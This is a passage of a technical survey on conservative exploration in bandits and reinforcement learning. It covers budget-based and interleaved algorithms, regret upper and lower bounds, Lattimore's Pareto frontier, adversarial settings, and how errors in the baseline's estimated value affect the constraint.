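In the simulated bandit of the earlier sections, which has the same V_b, Δ_b and α, the bound 2√(nAL) for four unknown arms and 10,000 rounds gives C² = 288. Budget-Exploration then has to build up its budget for 9,600 rounds, which leaves the last 400 for exploring. BudgetFirst would need 34,000 rounds to build up its budget, so it never explores.

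The algorithm requires a numerical value for C, and proven constants are large. Yang and colleagues quote a standard regret bound for UCB of 8√(AT·log T) plus a small term. For 100 arms and a million rounds, this makes C about 297 instead of 10. The required savings grow with the square of C, so they would take almost three million baseline rounds to build up, which is longer than the run. An operator could pick a smaller C because the learner usually does better than its bound, but this loses the guarantee, since Budget-Exploration never checks the constraint after the handover. With the savings of 167 from the example, a learner that earned nothing would violate the constraint after about 370 rounds.

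The baseline gap Δ_b poses a similar problem, because the operator rarely knows how good the best policy is. Overestimating the gap makes the savings too small. Setting it to zero is always safe but requires more savings. In the example, this raises B to 500, and the learner has to save for 10,000 rounds instead of 3,333.

### Interleaving: LCBCE

The second algorithm of Yang and colleagues, LCBCE ("lower confidence bound for conservative exploration"), needs neither C nor Δ_b. Before each episode, the base learner proposes a policy and supplies lower confidence bounds on the values of that policy and of all the policies it has run. LCBCE subtracts each lower bound from (1−α)V_b and sums the differences to get a pessimistic estimate of these policies' total shortfall. If κ times the number of past baseline episodes is at least as large as this estimate, LCBCE runs the proposed policy. Otherwise,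 it runs the baseline policy and the base learner waits.

With UCB as the base learner, this is essentially the test of Conservative UCB, and Yang and colleagues note that all the earlier papers follow the same template. Their contribution is a simpler and often tighter analysis. It assumes that the base learner's regret is at most C√m after m episodes and that its lower bounds fall below the true values by at most C√m in total. The estimated shortfall is then at most

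2C√m − m(Δ_b + κ),

with one C√m for the regret and one for the estimation error. Its maximum is C²/(Δ_b + κ). This is four times the savings that Budget-Exploration needs, so in the example LCBCE may run the baseline for up to 13,333 rounds. The regret is of the same order as before.

Budget-Exploration always builds up its full budget, whereas LCBCE stops returning to the baseline as soon as the data justify it. A learner whose regret is far below its proven bound therefore benefits from LCBCE even if C is unknown. If the regret bound is wrong, LCBCE loses reward but still satisfies the constraint, as long as the lower bounds are valid.

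The printed pseudocode of LCBCE has a mistake in the test. A learner that followed it literally would never leave the baseline if the first proposed policy had a lower bound of zero. The condition in the paper's text is correct.

### Upper bounds for four settings

The theorems turn each known regret bound into a conservative one. The table gives C and the regret that the constraint adds to C√T, omitting constants and logarithms.

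| Setting | Base learner | C | Regret added by the constraint | Earlier bound on the added regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandit | UCB | √A | AΔ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) | A/κ |
| Linear bandit | LinUCB | d | d²Δ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) | the same |
| Tabular decision process | UCBVI | √(H³SA) | H³SAΔ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) | H⁵S²AΔ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) |
| Low-rank decision process | LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴) | d³H⁴Δ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) | none |

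For multi-armed bandits, the improvement over Wu and colleagues is the factor Δ_b/(κ + Δ_b), which is close to 1 when the baseline is poor and close to 0 when it is nearly optimal. For linear bandits, the new bound has the same order as CLUCB's. In the tabular setting, conservative UCBVI has a penalty larger by a factor of S·H², which is 2,000 with 20 states and 10 steps per episode.

In a low-rank process, the number of states may be infinite, but the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state-action pair. LSVI-UCB is an optimistic learner that estimates values by regression on these features. Its regret bound does not depend on the number of states, so it is better than the tabular bound when the number of state-action pairs, SA, exceeds d³H. With ten features and ten steps, that threshold is 10,000 pairs.

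A better base learner immediately gives a better conservative one. Yang and colleagues mention ELEANOR, an algorithm for low-rank processes with a regret of √(d²H⁴T). Using it in Budget-Exploration would reduce the penalty by a factor of d. The four bounds describe the worst case, and the paper leaves open whether the same method can give bounds that grow only logarithmically with time on a given problem, as the Conservative UCB bound does.

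### What the base learner must supply

The theorems require the regret bound C√m to hold with high probability after every number of episodes m, not just at a single horizon. A learner designed for a million rounds may have the same final regret as the one in the example, 10,000, but incur all of it at the start. If the best arm has a mean of 0.6, the learner could earn nothing for the first 16,667 rounds and play that arm from then on. Its shortfall would reach 7,500 instead of 167, and covering it would take 150,000 rounds of playing the baseline.

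UCBVI does not quite meet this requirement, because its proven bound contains the extra term of order S²AH³ mentioned in the background section. The term does not grow with m, but it adds directly to the required budget. With 20 states, five actions, ten steps, V_b = 5, Δ_b = 1 and α = 0.1, Budget-Exploration needs about 33,000 baseline episodes without the extra term and several million with it, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table's entry for tabular processes therefore holds only for learners whose bound has no such term, such as MVP, and the proof for MVP came a year after the reduction.

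LCBCE also needs lower bounds on the values of the policies that the learner actually runs. The method that Yang and colleagues give for tabular processes does not guarantee such bounds. Like conservative UCBVI, it works backwards and subtracts the bonus, but at each step it takes the action with the highest pessimistic value instead of the optimistic policy's action. This gives a lower bound on the value of the optimal policy, but the optimistic policy may be much worse.

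The recipe can fail even in a bandit, the one-state case. Suppose the learner has played one arm thousands of times and has a lower bound of 0.58 on its mean, while a second arm, which it has never tried, always gives a reward of 0. UCB plays the second arm. The recipe assigns this play the highest lower bound among all arms, 0.58, although its true value is 0. With a baseline of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner counts the play as adding 0.13 to its budget, when it actually uses up 0.45. If there are many such arms, the learner will violate the constraint and its test will not detect the violation. The recipe for low-rank processes has the same flaw. The recipes for multi-armed and linear bandits are correct, and the results for Budget-Exploration do not depend on lower bounds.

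Conservative UCBVI evaluates the policy the learner runs, so its test is sound, but its wider intervals reintroduce the factor of S. A sharper alternative would estimate the optimal policy's value with narrow intervals and account separately for the difference between that policy and the learner's, which shrinks as the learner improves. This would probably restore the order in the table, apart from terms that matter only early on, but Yang and colleagues do not carry out this analysis.

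Many learners used in practice have no valid confidence bounds. A neural network, for example, predicts a policy's value without a guaranteed margin of error, so LCBCE cannot use it safely. GenCB, the scheme of Du and colleagues, counts received rewards instead and needs no confidence bounds. The constraint holds for any base learner, even one without a regret bound. Du and colleagues need the regret bound only to show that the learner will eventually stop relying on the baseline. They also apply GenCB to combinatorial problems, where the learner chooses a set of items in each round, such as the links of a path through a network.

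CLUCB2's estimate, the rewards received minus a margin for chance, also works for episodes. Returns lie between 0 and H, so after m exploratory episodes a margin of order H√m is enough, with high probability, even if nothing is known about how the base learner works. For tabular processes, H√m is smaller than the learner's regret bound √(H³SAm), so the margin does not change the order of the required budget. Using this estimate in place of the flawed recipe would give the tabular and low-rank bounds in the table for any learner with a suitable regret bound. The drawback is that the learner has to value each new policy at zero before running it, even when it knows a good deal about it.

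Recent papers differ in what they require of the black box. In *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026), it is a regression method that predicts each action's reward and cost from the current context. The method doesn't have to provide confidence intervals, but its total squared prediction error must be bounded. Such bounds exist for finite sets of candidate functions and for linear functions, for example. The paper suggests using a neural network in practice, but a network does not come with such a bound. The constraint applies to a separate cost, not to the shortfall against a baseline, so the scheme is not a substitute for LCBCE.

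*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* mixes the base learner with the baseline in every round instead of alternating between them. Its algorithm, DUET, gives the learner's suggestion a weight, initially one half, and gives the baseline the rest. DUET runs in phases, each with a fresh base learner and a fixed weight. It estimates how far the learner and the baseline have each fallen behind the best fixed action, using the observed losses. If the learner's shortfall exceeds a threshold R, DUET doubles R and restarts with a lower weight. If the baseline's shortfall exceeds 4R first, the learner has beaten the baseline by at least 3R, and DUET doubles the weight.

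The rule keeps the expected loss relative to the baseline small. A phase that ends with a doubling of the weight has gained about 3R·w over the baseline, since the learner's suggestions count only with weight w. The next phase, with weight 2w, can lose about 2R·w, which is less than that gain. Only the first phase after each restart has no earlier gain to offset its losses, and its weight is so small that it can lose at most about as much as a single round can. The number of restarts grows logarithmically with time, so the expected total loss does too.

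This scheme needs more from the base learner than an expected regret bound at a fixed horizon, because the length of a phase depends on the data. A run of lucky estimates can make an action look better than it is, which can end the phase just when the learner's regret against that action looks largest. The paper therefore proves a stronger bound for its two base learners, on the expected regret against whichever action looks best when the phase stops. It also shows that the baseline must cover all arms. Otherwise, keeping the loss relative to the baseline logarithmic at all times can force regret of order T/log T against the best action, which is nearly linear in T.

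## How regret grows as the allowed loss shrinks

The algorithms in the previous sections have upper bounds on the regret that the constraint adds. Such a bound may be large only because the algorithm is inefficient or the proof is loose. A lower bound holds for every algorithm, so it shows how much of the added regret comes from the constraint itself.

### The price in a bandit

Wu and colleagues proved the first lower bound in 2016, for a bandit with a default arm of mean μ_0 and A−1 alternatives. They consider any algorithm whose expected total reward after n rounds is at least (1−α)μ_0·n, whatever the means of the alternatives are. For some choice of those means, the algorithm's expected regret is at least the larger of

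(A−1)/(51.5κ) and √((A−1)n)/7.2.

The square-root term is the usual regret from learning in a bandit. The κ term arises because the constraint limits how much data the learner can collect. Suppose every alternative is worse than the default arm by Δ. The learner may lose κn in total, so it can play the alternatives at most κn/Δ times, and at least one of them gets no more than κn/((A−1)Δ) plays. The learner needs about 1/Δ² plays to tell whether that arm is worse than the default by Δ or better by Δ, and it cannot collect that many if Δ is below about (A−1)/(κn). If the arm is in fact better, the learner loses Δ in most of the n rounds by neglecting it. For Δ near that threshold, this adds up to a regret of order (A−1)/κ.

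With 100 alternatives, μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the constraint term in the bound is 388. It is larger than the square-root term for runs between 10,000 rounds, the shortest the theorem covers, and about 78,000 rounds. For α above 0.078, the theorem's conditions require runs so long that the square-root term is always larger, so the bound is the same as it would be without a constraint.

### The general lower bound

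Yang and colleagues turn any lower bound for unconstrained learning into one for conservative learning. Suppose that for every unconstrained learner there is an environment in which its regret after m episodes is at least ξ√m. Then every conservative learner has, in some environment and for large enough T, a regret after T episodes of at least the order of

max{ ξ√T, ξ²Δ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)) }.

The constant ξ corresponds to C in the upper bounds. The proof reverses the budget calculation of the previous section, and readers can check each step on that section's example, with V_b = 0.5, Δ_b = 0.1, κ = 0.05 and a constant of 10.

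1. The exploratory episodes of a conservative learner, taken by themselves, form a run of some unconstrained learner. After m = ξ²/(4(κ + Δ_b)²) of them, which is 1,111 in the example, its regret in some environment is at least ξ√m, or 333.
2. The constraint tolerates a regret of κ + Δ_b per exploratory episode, which comes to 167. The learner is therefore still short of the requirement by at least ξ²/(4(κ + Δ_b)), which is also 167.
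3. Only baseline episodes can cover this shortfall, and each of them contributes κ. The learner needs at least 3,333 of them.
4. Each baseline episode has a regret of Δ_b, so the total is at least 333.

A learner could avoid step 1 by exploring less than this, but it would then play the baseline in nearly all of the T episodes and incur regret Δ_b each time. The theorem requires T to be large enough for this to add up to at least as much regret, which means about 14,400 episodes in the example. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish two cases. Either the learner plays the baseline often and incurs its gap each time, or it plays the baseline too rarely to stay within the allowed loss while exploring as much as learning requires.

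The proof does not cover whether the hard environment in step 1 can also have the baseline gap Δ_b, but in a bandit it can. The means in that environment differ by an amount of order √(A/m), the same order as κ + Δ_b, so a default arm can have a mean Δ_b below the best arm's.

Wu and colleagues' bound lacks the factor Δ_b/(κ + Δ_b) because the bound is for the worst-case baseline gap. In the case that produces their term (A−1)/κ, Δ_b is more than twelve times κ, so the factor is above 0.9 and the two results agree.

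For multi-armed bandits, linear bandits and tabular decision processes with restarts, ξ² is of order A, d² and H³SA, respectively. These values match the upper bounds of the previous section up to logarithmic factors. In low-rank processes, ξ² is of order d²H³, while the best upper bound in that section's table has d³H⁴. The same gap exists without a constraint, so it reflects limited knowledge of learning in these processes.

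The upper and lower bounds match only in their order of growth. For bandits, the proven value of ξ is √(A−1)/27, which is 0.37 for 100 arms, so the added regret in the example is at least 0.45. The proven constant for UCB over a million rounds is about 297, which makes the upper bound roughly 294,000. An operator has to simulate a particular system to find out how much regret the constraint adds.

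### Two regimes

Budget-Exploration adds C²Δ_b/(4κ(κ + Δ_b)) to the regret. The table shows how this term depends on α in the example, where C√T is 10,000 after a million rounds.

| α | κ | Baseline rounds | Added regret | Relative to C√T after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 286 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3,333 | 333 | 3% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 47,619 | 4,762 | 48% |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 497,512 | 49,751 | 498% |

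When κ is far below Δ_b, the extra regret is close to C²/(4κ), so halving α roughly doubles it. The last two rows are in this regime, and there a tenfold cut in α multiplies the extra regret by 10.4. When κ is far above Δ_b, the extra regret is close to Δ_b·C²/(4κ²), so halving α roughly quadruples it.

The difference comes from what limits the shortfall. A smaller κ always means that each baseline round saves less. If the baseline is nearly optimal, a smaller κ also means that the learner has to save more, because κ is the main thing that offsets the regret of exploration. If the baseline is poor, the learner soon finds a better policy, and the gains from that policy limit the shortfall whatever κ is.

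The formula overestimates the regret added by the constraint when α is close to 1. At α = 1 it still gives 8, although the constraint then has no effect.

### Long runs and short runs

The extra regret from the constraint does not grow with the number of rounds T, while the regret from learning grows as C√T. Making the run four times as long therefore halves the ratio of the extra regret to C√T. With α = 0.01, the extra regret is 48% of C√T after a million rounds and 4.8% after 100 million. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

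A short run may end before the learner has built up enough margin above the required return to start exploring. With α = 0.01, it plays only the baseline for the first 47,619 rounds, and its regret by then is 4,762. This is more than double the bound of 2,182 for an unconstrained learner over the same number of rounds.

With α = 0.1, however, the learner finishes saving after 3,333 rounds with a regret of 333, below the unconstrained bound of 577. An unconstrained learner has no guarantee of beating the baseline this early, so the constraint adds little regret. In general, the regret from saving exceeds C√T at some point in the run only if κ is below about a fifth of Δ_b, which here means α below 0.04.

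An operator planning a longer run can choose a smaller α. The extra regret from the constraint reaches C√T at α ≈ 0.005 for a million rounds and at α ≈ 0.0005 for 100 million.

### A constraint that tightens with the horizon

Some operators will want to limit the total loss over the whole run instead of the loss per round, which requires a smaller α for longer runs. Wu and colleagues consider α = n^(−a) for a run of n rounds. In the worst case, the constraint then adds regret of order n^a, which is smaller than the usual √n regret when a is below 1/2 and larger when a is above 1/2.

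If α is of order 1/n, the exploration budget for the whole run stays constant as n grows. With n = 10,000, α = 1/n and μ_0 = 0.5, the learner may lose 0.5 in total, enough for a single play that earns nothing. Wu and colleagues call this case trivially hard.

The constraint adds less regret when the baseline arm is nearly optimal, because the learner loses little in each baseline round. In the example with κ = 0.05, lowering Δ_b from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the number of baseline rounds from 3,333 to about 9,800 but cuts the added regret from 333 to 9.8. With a gap this small, exploration may not be worthwhile, since playing the baseline for all million rounds gives a regret of 1,000, a tenth of the unconstrained learner's bound.

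Wu and colleagues argue that even a tiny α adds little regret to Conservative UCB if the default arm is close to optimal and most other arms are clearly worse, because UCB soon discards the bad arms. If Δ_b is about n^(−b_0) and the smallest gap among the suboptimal alternatives is about n^(−b), they estimate that the constraint adds regret of order n^(a + min{0, b − b_0}).

This leaves out the best arm. In the theorem's sum, the best arm's term is Δ_b/Δ_b = 1, so it adds 6L/κ, which is already of order n^a, to the bound however small Δ_b is. The earlier calculation, in which the best arm's estimated contribution peaks at L/(Δ_b + κ), gives a more precise term of LΔ_b/(κ(κ + Δ_b)). This is much smaller than L/κ only if Δ_b is much smaller than κ. Clearly bad alternatives therefore reduce the bound by at most a factor of about A. A larger reduction requires the default arm to be closer to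 the optimum than the allowed loss.

### Baselines that teach nothing

Step 1 of Yang and colleagues' proof treats the exploratory episodes as a complete learning run, which is valid only if the learner gains no information from baseline episodes. The paper's model meets this condition because the default arm gives a fixed, known reward, and in a decision process the baseline policy gives a fixed reward and ends the episode immediately.

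Running a real baseline policy provides information about rewards and transitions in the states it visits, as the partly random baseline did in the maintenance experiment. The lower bound still holds for the worst case, since some baselines provide no useful information, but improving on a particular baseline may incur much less regret.

At the opposite extreme, full information, the learner sees after each round what every action would have earned, as an investor sees the prices of shares they did not buy. It can therefore follow the baseline while learning about the alternatives, without earning less than the baseline.

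*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) describes Hutter and Poland's 2005 method, in which each action starts with a weight ρ. Over n rounds, the learner's regret relative to an action is of order √(n·log(1/ρ)). If the default action gets a weight of 1 − 1/n and the others share the rest equally, the regret relative to the default is roughly constant in n. Ignoring constants, with four alternatives and 10,000 rounds, the regret relative to any other action is about 326, compared with 127 if all five actions start with equal weights.

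Protecting a baseline adds some regret even with full information. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* cites a 2008 theorem by Even-Dar and colleagues in which the baseline is the uniform average of two actions. A learner whose regret relative to the better action is of order √T must, in the worst case, also fall behind the average by order √T. To protect the average better than this, the learner must accept slightly more than √T regret relative to the better action, such as an extra logarithmic factor.

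### Lattimore's frontier

In a bandit, favouring one action costs far more. Lattimore writes B_i for the worst-case regret relative to arm i and proves that, up to constants,

B_i ≥ the sum over all other arms j of n/B_j,

unless B_i is already as large as n. The argument is again about detection. To keep its regret relative to arm j within B_j, the learner must notice if arm j is better than the favoured arm by more than about B_j/n. This takes about (n/B_j)² plays of arm j. If arm j is in fact worse by B_j/n, those plays cost n/B_j, and the learner has to pay this for every arm j.

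With five arms and 10,000 rounds, a learner that treats all arms alike can have a regret of about 200 relative to each, ignoring constants. If it lowers its regret relative to the default arm to 20, its regret relative to some other arm rises to at least 2,000. If it lowers the first regret to 4, the second reaches 10,000, the largest possible. A learner with constant regret relative to one arm may therefore never find a better one.

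The conservative constraint allows a regret of κn relative to the default arm. Putting B_0 = κn into Lattimore's inequality gives a regret of at least order (A−1)/κ relative to some other arm, which matches the extra regret that Wu and colleagues found. They note that their theorem almost follows from his, except that his assumes the learner does not know μ_0, whereas their learner may know it.

The inequality also gives the run length at which the allowance covers the loss from learning. Once n exceeds about (A−1)/κ², the allowance κn is larger than √((A−1)n), so a learner that treats all arms alike meets the requirement at the end of the run. For five arms and κ = 0.05, this takes about 1,600 rounds.

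Lattimore's algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, achieves any allowed combination of targets up to a constant factor. The operator chooses a target B_i for each arm. Like UCB, the algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average, but the bonus disappears after (n/B_i)² plays. It then subtracts B_i/n from the total, so an arm with a large target must look clearly better than the default arm before the algorithm prefers it.

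Wu and colleagues simulated a bandit with 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1. Their tuning formula gives a regret target of 143 for the default arm, where the constraint would allow 500, and 280 for each alternative. But Lattimore's proof guarantees only that regret stays within 252 times these targets, and 252 times 143 is far more than the whole run can lose. The low regret that Unbalanced MOSS had in that simulation is therefore an empirical result that the proof does not guarantee.

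In Lattimore's own test with ten arms and 5,000 rounds, Unbalanced MOSS beat ordinary MOSS only when the best arm was one of the two with the lowest targets.

### Baselines that try every action

Playing a baseline that chooses at random among all actions is a form of exploration, so Lattimore's result about a single favoured arm does not apply. Such a baseline gives the learner more information than a default arm that provides none, but less than full information.

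*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies baselines that play every action with probability at least p. Its algorithm has an expected regret of at most 1 relative to the baseline over the whole run. Its regret relative to the best fixed action is of order √T/p, up to logarithmic factors. Both results hold even if an adversary chooses the losses.

The algorithm uses the phased mixing scheme that DUET later extended. After each round, it estimates the loss of the action it took by dividing the observed loss by the probability of taking that action, and it sets the estimates for all other actions to zero. These estimates are correct on average for every action. The baseline keeps part of the weight until the last phase, so the probabilities cannot fall close to zero and the estimates stay bounded.

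The dependence on p is partly unavoidable. Over T rounds the baseline plays its rarest action about pT times, which is only enough to detect an advantage of about 1/√(pT) or larger. Missing an advantage of that size in every round adds up to a regret of about √(T/p), and Müller and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for algorithms with constant regret relative to the baseline. For p = 0.01, their upper bound is 100√T and their lower bound is 10√T. They can close this gap if the losses are random draws from fixed distributions.

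With the constants in the published algorithm, the learner takes over from the baseline very slowly. In a 10,000-round run of the simulated bandit, with a baseline that picks uniformly among the five arms, the learner's weight starts at 1/897 and doubles only when the baseline's estimated loss exceeds the best arm's by 1,794. This baseline earns 0.14 less per round than the best arm, or 1,400 less over the run, so the learner usually keeps its initial weight to the end.

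Müller and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Their baseline was an equilibrium strategy that does not lose on average. They ran each experiment five times, for 1,000 rounds each time. Against two opponents with fixed weaknesses, the method at first won about as much as the equilibrium strategy, then began to exploit the weaknesses. An unconstrained learner lost money before it started to win. Against a third opponent, who played at random a fifth of the time, the method did only slightly better than the equilibrium strategy.

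DUET, from *Three Worlds*, weakens the requirement on the baseline when an action consists of several arms, such as the links of a route. The baseline has to use every link sometimes, but not every route. In an ordinary bandit with five arms and a uniform baseline, DUET's guarantee limits the expected loss relative to the baseline to 32 after 640 rounds, which is exactly what the conservative constraint allows by then with κ = 0.05. From that point on, DUET satisfies the constraint on average. Its regret bound depends on the baseline's coverage p instead of κ.

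*Three Worlds* uses a two-armed example to prove that the baseline must cover every arm. The baseline always plays an arm whose loss is 1/2, and the other arm is slightly better or slightly worse. If the algorithm's expected loss relative to the baseline never exceeds B, then either B is at least √T/30 or the regret relative to the better arm can reach T/(330B). If B is about log T, the lower bound T/(330B) exceeds √T only after about 30 million rounds.

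These results are less useful when the baseline is a single default arm, such as Zonlex's existing page. The operator could make the baseline informative by showing alternatives to a fraction α/2 of visitors, which uses at most half of the allowed loss. With α = 0.1 and four alternatives, each alternative is shown with probability 0.0125, and Müller and colleagues' bound becomes 80 times √T. This multiplies the regret by a constant, whereas Conservative UCB's penalty is an added term that matters less as the run goes on.

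### Adversarial rewards

All the results so far except the last two assume that each arm has a fixed mean. Wu and colleagues study adversarial bandits in which only the default arm has a fixed reward, the known constant μ_0. Their algorithm runs an ordinary adversarial bandit learner subject to the same test of received rewards that GenCB later used, so the constraint holds with certainty.

The added regret is of order A/κ², up to logarithms, instead of A/κ. Let t be the last round in which the algorithm has to play the default arm. By then it has fallen behind the default arm by at most C√t, while the constraint has allowed a loss of κt. The algorithm plays the default arm only if its loss is close to the allowance, so κt is at most about C√t, and t is at most about C²/κ². The proof bounds the regret in each round up to t by 1, the full reward range.

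With fixed means, a larger baseline gap increases the regret of each baseline round but lets exploration recover its losses sooner. An adversary can make an alternative excellent in rounds when the learner must play the default arm and no better than the default when the learner explores. The learner then incurs the higher regret without the faster recovery. With C = 10, κ = 0.05 and μ_0 = 0.5, the budget calculation gives up to 10,000 baseline rounds with a regret of up to 0.5 each, for a total of up to 5,000. With fixed means, the added regret cannot exceed C²/(4κ) = 500, whatever the gap.

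The proven bound is far larger. For four alternatives, 10,000 rounds, κ = 0.05 and a failure probability of 1/n, the added term is about 90 million.

In 2016, Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the extra factor of 1/κ comes from their algorithm, a loose analysis or the problem itself. Random rewards are a special case of adversarial ones, so the constraint must add regret of at least order A/κ in the adversarial setting too. Lattimore's adversarial algorithm modifies the standard method Exp3 by giving the default arm a larger initial weight. It achieves this order up to logarithmic factors when the constraint has to hold only on average and only in the last round. If the problem itself causes the extra factor, it must come from requiring the constraint to hold in every round or more reliably than just on average.

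The results of Müller and colleagues and of *Three Worlds* have no 1/κ² term, but they limit only the expected loss and need a baseline that tries every arm. They do not answer Wu and colleagues' question for the case of a single default arm and a constraint that must hold throughout the run.

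## Estimating what the baseline is worth

The algorithms so far use the baseline's value V_b in two places. It sets the requirement of (1−α)V_b per round. It also sets the credit for each round in which the learner followed the baseline, because most algorithms count such a round at V_b and not at the reward it happened to bring. Suppose that in t rounds the learner has followed the baseline n times, and that its exploratory rounds are worth E in total. The exploration budget is then

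n·V_b + E − (1−α)·t·V_b = E + (n − (1−α)t)·V_b.

The two uses partly cancel, so V_b enters the constraint only multiplied by the net count n − (1−α)t. If the net count is not negative and rewards cannot be negative, the learner complies whatever V_b is. With α = 0.1, the net count stays at or above zero as long as at least nine rounds in ten go to the baseline, so Conservative UCB can make its first exploratory play in round 10 for any μ_0. Once exploration takes up more than a tenth of the rounds, the net count is negative, and the exploratory rounds have to earn an amount that depends on V_b.

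### The effect of a wrong value

Most papers assume that the learner knows V_b. Wu and colleagues find this reasonable for a default action that has long been in use, and Kazerouni and colleagues note that a company already has data about its own strategy. Du and colleagues assume it "for ease of analysis". The assumption is still common. For example, in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, from 2026, the learner knows the baseline's action and its reward in every round.

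If the learner's estimate of V_b is off by ε, its estimate of the budget is off by ε times the net count. Suppose V_b = 0.5, α = 0.1, and the learner used the baseline in 2,000 of 10,000 rounds. The net count is 2,000 − 0.9 × 10,000 = −7,000, so the exploratory rounds must earn at least 3,500. If the learner estimates V_b as 0.45, it requires only 3,150 from those rounds. Its check can then pass with a total return of 4,150, although the constraint requires 4,500.

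Any understatement of the baseline's value can therefore lead to a violation once the net count is negative. Understating it by ε lowers the required return by (1−α)ε per round. When ε reaches κ/(1−α), which is 0.056 here, the learner may in the long run lose twice as much per round as the constraint allows.

Overstating V_b by ε is safe for a learner that checks its budget, but it slows learning. It raises the bar by (1−α)ε per round, which reduces the margin Δ_b + κ that offsets the regret of exploration. In the reduction section's example, with C = 10 and Δ_b = 0.1, an overstatement of 0.05 raises the required savings from 167 to 238. If the overstatement exceeds (Δ_b + κ)/(1−α), which is 0.167 in this example, the bar is higher than the value of the optimal policy. Even the optimal policy then uses up the budget, so the learner has to keep returning to the baseline and its regret grows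 linearly with time.

Conservative UCB goes wrong at a smaller overstatement of μ_0, because it also uses μ_0 as the default arm's upper confidence bound. If the supplied μ_0 is higher than the best arm's mean, the default arm eventually looks best and the learner settles on it. In the simulated bandit, this happens when μ_0 is overstated by just over 0.1.

For Budget-Exploration, the safe error is the opposite one, underestimating V_b, because the algorithm uses V_b to calculate how much each baseline round saves and never checks the budget afterwards. With the baseline gap set to zero, it should play the baseline for C²/(4κ²) = 10,000 rounds. If the operator overestimates V_b as 0.55, it stops after 8,264 rounds with savings of 413, short of the 500 needed in the worst case.

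### How much history is enough

The baseline's logged rewards are direct samples of its value, so the operator can simply average them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N independent rewards between 0 and 1 lies within ε of the true mean with probability at least 1−δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, estimating V_b to within κ takes about 1,060 records, but that estimate is far too coarse to be useful. Reducing the error to κ/10 takes 106,000 records, or eleven days for a site with 10,000 visitors a day. The operator can then give the learner the upper end of the interval, which overstates V_b by at most 0.01. This raises the required savings in the example only from 167 to 177.

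The number of records grows with 1/κ². With α = 0.01, reaching the same relative accuracy takes 10.6 million records, almost three years of traffic. Rare rewards also make κ small. If one visitor in a hundred clicks, V_b is 0.01, and κ is 0.001 for α = 0.1. Estimating V_b to within κ/10 then takes about ten million visitors, even with the small variance of such rewards.

Logs from a process without restarts contain less information than their length suggests. In the machine example, where the gain at normal speed is 0.8, running and jammed periods are long, so consecutive steps are usually in the same state. The variance of a long average is 19 times what it would be for independent steps. Estimating the gain to within κ/10 = 0.008 therefore takes about 500,000 steps instead of 26,000. CUCRL2 also requires the baseline's bias, which the operator has to estimate from the same log.

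Even a very accurate estimate of V_b provides little information about the alternatives. Kazerouni and colleagues note that in a linear bandit, data from the baseline alone may determine the unknown weights only in the subspace spanned by the features of the actions the baseline takes.

### Learning the value online

If there is no usable log, the learner can estimate μ_0 while it runs. Wu and colleagues change Conservative UCB in two ways. The default arm gets a confidence interval like any other arm, and the budget test becomes

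(sum over the alternatives of N_i·λ_i) + λ_J + (N_0 − (1−α)t)·U_0 ≥ 0,

where U_0 is the default arm's upper confidence bound. A single bound multiplies the whole net count. If the count is negative, U_0 is the pessimistic choice, because a better default arm means a larger requirement. If the count is positive, U_0 overstates the budget, but the plays of the default arm then satisfy the constraint by themselves and the error does no harm.

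Having to estimate μ_0 makes no difference in the early phase. As long as every alternative has a lower bound of zero, the test passes exactly when the net count is at least zero, so the first exploratory play still comes in round 10 at the earliest. Later, the estimate makes the test stricter. Suppose 1,400 of 2,000 rounds went to the default arm, and its observed average equals its true mean of 0.5. With the tighter interval formula and an error probability of one in 10,000, its upper bound is 0.613. The net count is −400, so the alternatives must have a pessimistic total of at least 245, compared with 200 if μ_0 were known.

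The regret keeps its order because a conservative learner plays the default arm most. Consider again the last round in which the budget test forces the learner back to the default arm. If the learner has played that arm fewer than 16L/Δ_b² times, those plays have added at most 16L/Δ_b to the regret, which is the same order as any other suboptimal arm adds under UCB. If it has played the arm more often, U_0 is at most μ_0 + Δ_b/2. The learner's bar is then too high, but the best arm still exceeds it by at least κ + Δ_b/2, and the earlier argument holds with this smaller margin.

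In the theorem, the factor 6 in the penalty becomes 7, and the default arm joins the alternatives in the first sum. (The published proof sets the threshold at 4L/Δ_b² plays, because it again allows for one half-width where two are needed. This affects only the constants.)

*Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021) uses the same test for ranked lists, which a user reads from the top until they find an item worth clicking. Its proof that the constraint holds also treats positive and negative net counts separately.

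### Bounding the same number twice

Kazerouni and colleagues handle an unknown baseline with CLUCB2, a variant of CLUCB. They first cancel the part of the requirement that baseline rounds satisfy by themselves. The exploratory rewards plus α times the baseline's reward in the baseline rounds must then be at least (1−α) times what the baseline would have earned in the exploratory rounds. To check this, CLUCB2 uses the lowest plausible value of each term in the sum and the highest plausible value of what the baseline would have earned.

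The variant also learns from baseline rounds, whose data CLUCB discards. It needs to know in advance a lower bound r_l on the baseline's expected reward in every round, so the baseline is not completely unknown. It counts n·r_l as the reward from n baseline rounds whenever the confidence set gives a lower value.

When the baseline's value is unknown, the proven bound on the penalty is of order d²Δ_h/κ², where κ is α·r_l. When it is known, the bound is of order d²Δ_h/(κ(κ + Δ_l)). Kazerouni and colleagues say the two regret bounds have the same rate, which is true of their growth with time. But with κ = 0.05 and a constant baseline gap of 0.1, the κ-dependent factor is three times as large when the baseline is unknown.

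For CUCRL2, Garcelon and colleagues use separate estimates of the baseline's value for the return the learner must reach and the return it is credited with for following the baseline. They base the first on the most that the baseline could have earned so far, which they find by value iteration over the plausible processes. For the second, they use the least that the baseline could have earned in each episode that followed it. This is safe, but it assumes that the baseline is both as good and as bad as the data allow.

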